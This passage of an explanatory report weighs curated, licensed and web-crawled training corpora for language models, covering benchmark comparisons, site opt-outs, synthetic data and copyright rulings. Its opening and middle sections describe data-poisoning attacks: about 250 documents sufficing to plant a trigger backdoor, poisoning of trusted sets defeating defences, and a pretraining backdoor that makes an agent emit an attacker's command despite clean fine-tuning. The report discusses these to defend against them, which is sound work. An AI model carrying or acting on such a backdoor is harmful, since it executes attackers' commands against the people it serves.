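Souly and colleagues found that the success of backdoors with a trigger depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the corpus, so an attacker would still need about 250 documents to poison a smaller corpus. The share did matter in *Phantom Transfer*, where a dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Against an attack like that, a developer who cut the corpus to a tenth of its size would also cut the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs to a tenth.

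A smaller corpus is therefore no safer in itself. Any security gain has to come from fewer writers and more checking, and it can easily outweigh the disadvantage of being smaller. If a corpus is a thousand times smaller than a crawl but strangers can't write to it, an attacker has to find an insider or break in, which is much harder than posting comments.

Some defences against poisoning compare new data with a small set of examples that the developer believes to be clean, so that set needs particular care. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences on images, where performance collapsed even when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. With one defence, a single bad image among 100 made the results worse than choosing at random. Someone who can write to the trusted set can therefore get poisoned data into a far larger one.

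### Where control helps most

The strongest reason to prefer first-party data may be that its writers, like the publishers of signed datasets, have something to lose, while a stranger whose malicious comments fail can try again next month. But the risk of loss deters the writers only if the supplier records who wrote what.

A dishonest specialist is also easier to stop in advance, because the developer can limit how many examples each person contributes. With a limit of 20, 100 poisoned examples would have to come from at least five accounts, so an attacker would need accomplices or fake accounts that got past the supplier's identity checks. Nobody can set such a limit for the web, where one person can control thousands of sites and accounts.

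These measures suit fine-tuning data, where a few dozen bad examples can do harm and people can read a reasonable sample of the rest. With raw user logs, the developer would have to treat each conversation as data from an unknown outside contributor, even though it comes from the company's own servers.

Controlling the fine-tuning data doesn't repair a base model that learned from a poisoned crawl. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, all of the later training was clean, but the largest agent still produced the attacker's command. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's model on its own guidelines faces the same risk, however carefully its staff choose and sign those guidelines. Because nobody can guarantee that the original training data were clean, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent is allowed to do and checking risky commands before it runs them.

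## What curated corpora cost in size, coverage and performance

A developer could keep strangers' text out of the base model too by training it only on controlled data, but base models need enormous amounts of text. According to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba trained even its smallest Qwen 3 model, with 600 million weights, on 36 trillion tokens. Langlais and colleagues' own collection, which they describe as the largest made only of uncopyrighted and openly licensed text, has 2 trillion tokens.

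The web offers far more material than curated corpora. Common Crawl's archives are free to download and cover hobbies, minor languages and last month's news. A developer who gives this up will want to know how much worse the model will perform.

### How filtered web text overtook The Pile

Developers used to add books, papers and encyclopaedias to web text because they thought the web alone was too messy. The Pile, with 22 sources, was the best-known mixture. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released RefinedWeb, a filtered and deduplicated version of Common Crawl, and reported that models trained on it alone did better than models trained on The Pile.

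Later projects improved the filters. RefinedWeb relied mostly on fixed rules, such as limits on repetition. DCLM added a small program trained to recognise good text, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, added one that scores pages for educational value. Both datasets are still in use. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a small language model with a fully auditable training run, describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens, some 80% of them from the web. The mix includes DCLM's text and about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, limited to documents with higher scores.

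Because a good web corpus is also heavily curated, the developer's choice is whether to select from everything online or only from the much smaller amount of text it owns or has permission to use. Companies rarely publish tests of models trained only on their own data, so the best public evidence comes from models trained on openly licensed text, which anyone may reuse.

### The Common Pile on equal terms

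Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions and computer code. Cleaning and deduplication cut this to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, which they call the Comma dataset. They then trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, so any difference in the scores should come mainly from the data:

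| Dataset | Type of text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Heavily filtered web crawl | 48.2 | 73.4 | 29.1 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web crawl | 40.8 | 69.7 | 27.6 | 39.4 |
| Comma | Openly licensed, 30 sources | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 22 sources, many unlicensed | 35.8 | 66.8 | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed, many languages | 33.6 | 61.0 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
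| KL3M | Almost all government documents | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.3 | 34.2 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 50 | 25 | 29 |

(The last column is the average of the seven published scores. The paper's own averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.)

FineWeb beats Comma by 3.2 points, about a quarter of its lead over guessing. It beats OSCAR, another web dataset, by almost as much. Without modern filters, then, web text would have had hardly any advantage over openly licensed text in this test.

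Three tests of everyday knowledge account for about nine tenths of the gap between FineWeb and Comma. They include HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible way to continue a description, and PIQA, which covers practical household tasks. Kandpal and colleagues point out that personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport help most with HellaSwag, and that the Common Pile has few of these. They also report that Comma did best on two academic tests, MMLU and ARC, but it led FineWeb by only 0.4 points on MMLU, where both models were close to guessing, and tied with it on ARC.

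They also trained the Comma model, which has 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of the same data. It averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, compared with 48.6 to 54.5 for five models of the same size and budget trained on unlicensed text. Two of the tests measure programming, where Comma does unusually well. Without them it averages 58.9, about a point behind four of the five other models. Those models are also fairly old, so one trained on today's best filtered crawls would probably score higher.

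Qwen 3's 8-billion-weight model scored 71.3 on the same 11 tests, far ahead of Comma, but it had 36 times as much training. Meta's first Llama model, which was trained mostly on web text and had the same training budget as Comma, scored even lower than Comma. Qwen 3's lead must therefore come largely from the amount of training and newer methods, so it is weak evidence about the effect of licences.

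Comma's developers couldn't have used such a budget well. To reach one trillion tokens, they repeated many of their sources six times, and for a second model, trained on two trillion, they repeated some up to 16 times. Training on 36 trillion would take about 78 passes through the whole dataset, and a model learns less from each repetition. The open web can't easily fill the gap, because so little of it is openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for openly licensed pages and ended up with about 14.5 billion tokens after cleaning, compared with around 4.4 trillion tokens of web text in Olmo 3's training mix.

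### How strict should "permitted" be?

Different standards for permission produce very different corpora. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) explains why KL3M leaves out Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text. The licence requires credit, and adaptations must carry the same licence. The Wikimedia Foundation told KL3M's curators that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough, and it is very hard to trace a model's answer back to a particular article. Under this strict standard, KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, and it had the lowest score in Kandpal and colleagues' test.

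The curators also disagree about each other's data. Bommarito and colleagues write that they found a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text in Common Corpus after only a quick look. Kandpal and colleagues accept Wikipedia but reject OpenAlex, the catalogue that Common Corpus relies on for scientific papers, because its licence information is often wrong.

Common Corpus was at a disadvantage in that test because the questions were in English and much of its text isn't. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on it and tested them in many languages. The larger one, with 1.2 billion weights, scored 79.7% on a grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion (79.9%). On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored about 59% on both. Each question in these two tests has two possible answers, so guessing would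 score 50%. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but generous for reasoning. They acknowledge that 2 trillion tokens are enough only for small models.

### Removing the sites that object

A developer can also use web data but exclude sites whose owners object. Site owners specify what crawlers may collect in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl follows the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a site that began blocking AI crawlers in 2024 may still have pages in the 2019 archives.

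*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two Swiss language models whose developers applied websites' AI-crawler opt-outs retroactively. They took the largest domains in their web data, up to a million English and a million non-English, and fetched each one's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that site's pages from every archive back to 2013. They kept sites whose file they couldn't fetch. The filter removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their non-English tokens. Under this rule, someone who buys a lapsed domain can withdraw everything its previous owner published there.

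On seven tests of factual knowledge, many of them multilingual, the Apertus model with 8 billion weights averaged 56.9, and Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size averaged 53.2. With 70 billion weights, Apertus scored 58.9 and Llama 66.7. Both developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the amount of text doesn't explain Apertus's lower score at the larger size. The websites missing from Apertus's training data probably don't explain it either, since their absence would have hurt the smaller model as well. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that their two models perform unusually similarly, which suggests that something else limited the larger one. Both Apertus models are weak at mathematics and programming, but many of their rivals had an extra stage of training that improves these skills.

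Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, isolated the effect of the opt-outs by training one model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same dataset without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Both had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. On ten general tests, the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. Excluding one test, WinoGrande, turns this gain into a loss of 0.3, but both differences are negligible. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6 on the ten tests.

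The effect is small partly because other sites republish the text, so blocking a publisher's address doesn't keep all of its articles out of a corpus. When the opted-out sites were removed, the share of documents sharing a 50-token passage with the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

The losses were in narrower areas. The model without the opted-out sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting false claims written to fool a language model. Medical knowledge may suffer too, because health publishers are among the sites that opt out most. When Fan and colleagues gave a longer-trained model the missing medical pages near the end of its training, its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Its score on a second test, on public health and science, rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. These are single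 runs, and PubMedQA's test set has only 500 questions, so the first gain is eight more correct answers. The result gives a hospital reason to test for gaps in medical knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the gap is large.

The study can't show how much opt-outs will harm model performance in future. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the mixture of text, not of having less of it. A shortage would matter more to a developer who needs 15 trillion tokens. The study also counts only one kind of refusal. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that websites' terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older web dataset, while only 5% is fully blocked. A developer who also honoured the terms of service would lose much more text.

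### Small models and synthetic text

Some newer permissive corpora contain far less ordinary prose. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines openly licensed text with mathematics, code and worked instructions, much of it written by language models. In tests on models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, MixtureVitae beat the other permissive datasets by a wide margin and nearly matched FineWeb-Edu, but web datasets still gave the best results, particularly DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ.

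These rankings depend on model size. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which compares nine datasets under the same conditions, places MixtureVitae near the bottom for models with 130 million weights but level with FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. All the models in these tests are far smaller than leading models, so the order could easily change again at larger sizes.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports a result that favours controlled data. It describes SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by language models. SYNTH's developers trained three otherwise identical models with 600 million weights, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs from the web. Even after the Wikipedia and PDF models had extra training in answering questions, the SYNTH model led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open questions.

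The Wikipedia and PDF models each trained on about 150 billion tokens, so they had enough training, but they are weak baselines. The Wikipedia model trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, and both models scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Neither dataset is a broad filtered crawl like DCLM's. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic text can train a small model efficiently, but it doesn't show whether SYNTH would beat the best web data.

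A synthetic corpus also depends on the web, because the model that wrote it was probably trained on web text. The corpus can inherit some of the web's errors, as well as hidden traits like those in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments.

### Whose writing goes missing

A corpus that requires permission over-represents institutions that publish openly. Among the scientific papers in the Common Pile, 2.4 million are about medicine and fewer than 30,000 are about art. News makes up less than 0.04% of Comma's training mix because few newspapers allow free reuse of their articles. The Common Pile does cover recent years, however. About half of the material that Kandpal and colleagues could date was written in 2020 or later.

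Many of the books and newspapers in Common Corpus are old enough to be out of copyright. They often express outdated views on race and sex, so the curators built a filter for offensive passages. They also used a language model to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages, the model may rewrite the text instead of correcting it, leaving sentences in the corpus that the named author never wrote.

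Open licences don't guarantee accuracy. The Common Pile's list of openly licensed news sites includes Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. Anyone can put an open licence on a website for free, so a propaganda network could qualify for such a corpus in minutes. Strangers can also post to the wikis, GitHub discussions and question-and-answer site StackExchange that supply nearly 30% of Comma's training mix. The scores above therefore measure the performance lost by restricting licences, and a corpus that also excluded sources open to outside contributors would be smaller still.

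The web's biggest advantage in coverage may be its range of languages. The Common Pile is mostly English, and only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each in Common Corpus. Apertus used web text in 1,811 languages. Most of these have no large alternative to web text, and so little text exists in them that the developers applied quality filters to only 20 languages besides English. The training data for the others is therefore rougher.

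Web filters also exclude some people's writing. The stricter version of FineWeb-Edu keeps about 10% of FineWeb's text, and a filter that selects educational pages will probably discard most casual writing. Apertus's toxicity filter removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages, regardless of how much of the text is toxic. Its training examples count as harmful if they show any sign of bias or violence, so it could also remove a history of persecution or a personal account of racism.

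In Fan and colleagues' data, removing sites that opted out lowered the share of news and science and raised the share of personal blogs. Newspapers have staff who can edit their robots.txt files, but bloggers on shared platforms usually can't edit theirs and may not know the file exists.

### Bought books, pirated books and the courts

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a pretraining corpus even low wages would cost billions of dollars. Licensing contracts are usually confidential, so the best-known price for text comes from a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic.

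Anthropic bought print books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed the originals. It also downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. The New York law firm Sher Tremonte points out in *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) that Alsup never decided whether a company may pirate a book purely to train on it.

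Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, before fees. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million, according to the L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). The agreement covers past copying of the listed works, so authors can still sue over other books or over what Anthropic's models write.

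The $3,000 was the price of settling a lawsuit, and an ordinary copy of a book costs far less. At $50 per book for buying and scanning, which is probably a high estimate, a company could have acquired 7 million books for $350 million. With roughly 130,000 tokens each, those books would provide only about 0.9 trillion tokens, or 15% of Olmo 3's training mix, so buying books can improve a corpus but can't replace the web.

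The ruling also gives developers a legal reason to keep provenance records. A purchased e-book and a pirated copy can have the same hash, so a developer needs a receipt to show that it bought its copy.

Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes the first federal appeals court ruling on the subject, issued on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on summaries of points of law from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. The court held that this was not fair use, partly because it harmed a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data. But the judges distinguished ROSS's tool, which only retrieved existing passages, from systems that generate new text.

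The chatbot cases are at an earlier stage. In June 2025 another California judge ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but wrote that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Authors are still suing Meta, claiming it uploaded pirated books while downloading them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a New York court to declare its training fair use, and the request was still pending in early November.

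If other courts follow the ROSS decision, licensing could become harder to avoid. Each contract a publisher signs with an AI company is evidence of a market that unlicensed training might harm. A developer with a fully licensed corpus would not face that argument, while one that relies on a crawl would have to wait for the courts to rule on it.

### Mixed designs

Most developers can pretrain on a broad filtered crawl and use controlled, signed data for fine-tuning, testing and retrieval. Pretraining needs trillions of tokens, but the later stages need far less text, and people can check much of it. The hospital could choose a base model whose developer names its crawl archives, fine-tune it on licensed questions and answers, and let it search only signed guidelines.

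It should also keep a signed set of test questions that never appears online. Kandpal and colleagues had to drop WinoGrande from one set of tests because its questions were in their training data.

Apertus comes close to this design. Its developers pretrained on the web and removed data with restrictive licences from the later stages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which uses a different mixture. Its training data came mostly from public datasets, many based on web crawls, but 1.3% of the tokens in the first training phase came from Genios, a commercially licensed corpus. The developers list every source and how much of it they used, so outsiders can rebuild most of the public part. The developers can't redistribute the Genios text, so it is the hardest part for others to inspect. Publishing a signed root hash would at least pin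 the version they used.

People most worried about security would object that a mixed design protects the wrong stage, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived later training on clean data. They would have the hospital accept a smaller model trained entirely on controlled text, at least for narrow tasks. Comma's results on academic tests suggest that the loss in performance might be tolerable on such tasks, although Comma was trained on too much text from strangers to meet their standard.

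Defenders of web data would object to the later stages instead. Professionals write a medical publisher's questions and answers, while patients describe their symptoms in slang, with spelling mistakes and in many languages. A model fine-tuned only on the publisher's text may handle patients' questions worse than one also fine-tuned on forum posts. Licences also cost money every year, and Fan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large gain from adding the missing medical pages.

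Both complaints are reasonable. The hospital can test the second by giving the model real patients' questions before signing a contract. The first is harder to test because a hidden backdoor may never show up in an evaluation. How much a backdoor matters depends on what the hospital lets the model do. If the chatbot only answers questions and quotes the signed guideline beside each answer, staff can catch many errors. If it can also change prescriptions or run commands, a mixed design also needs the limits on actions that Hu and colleagues recommend.
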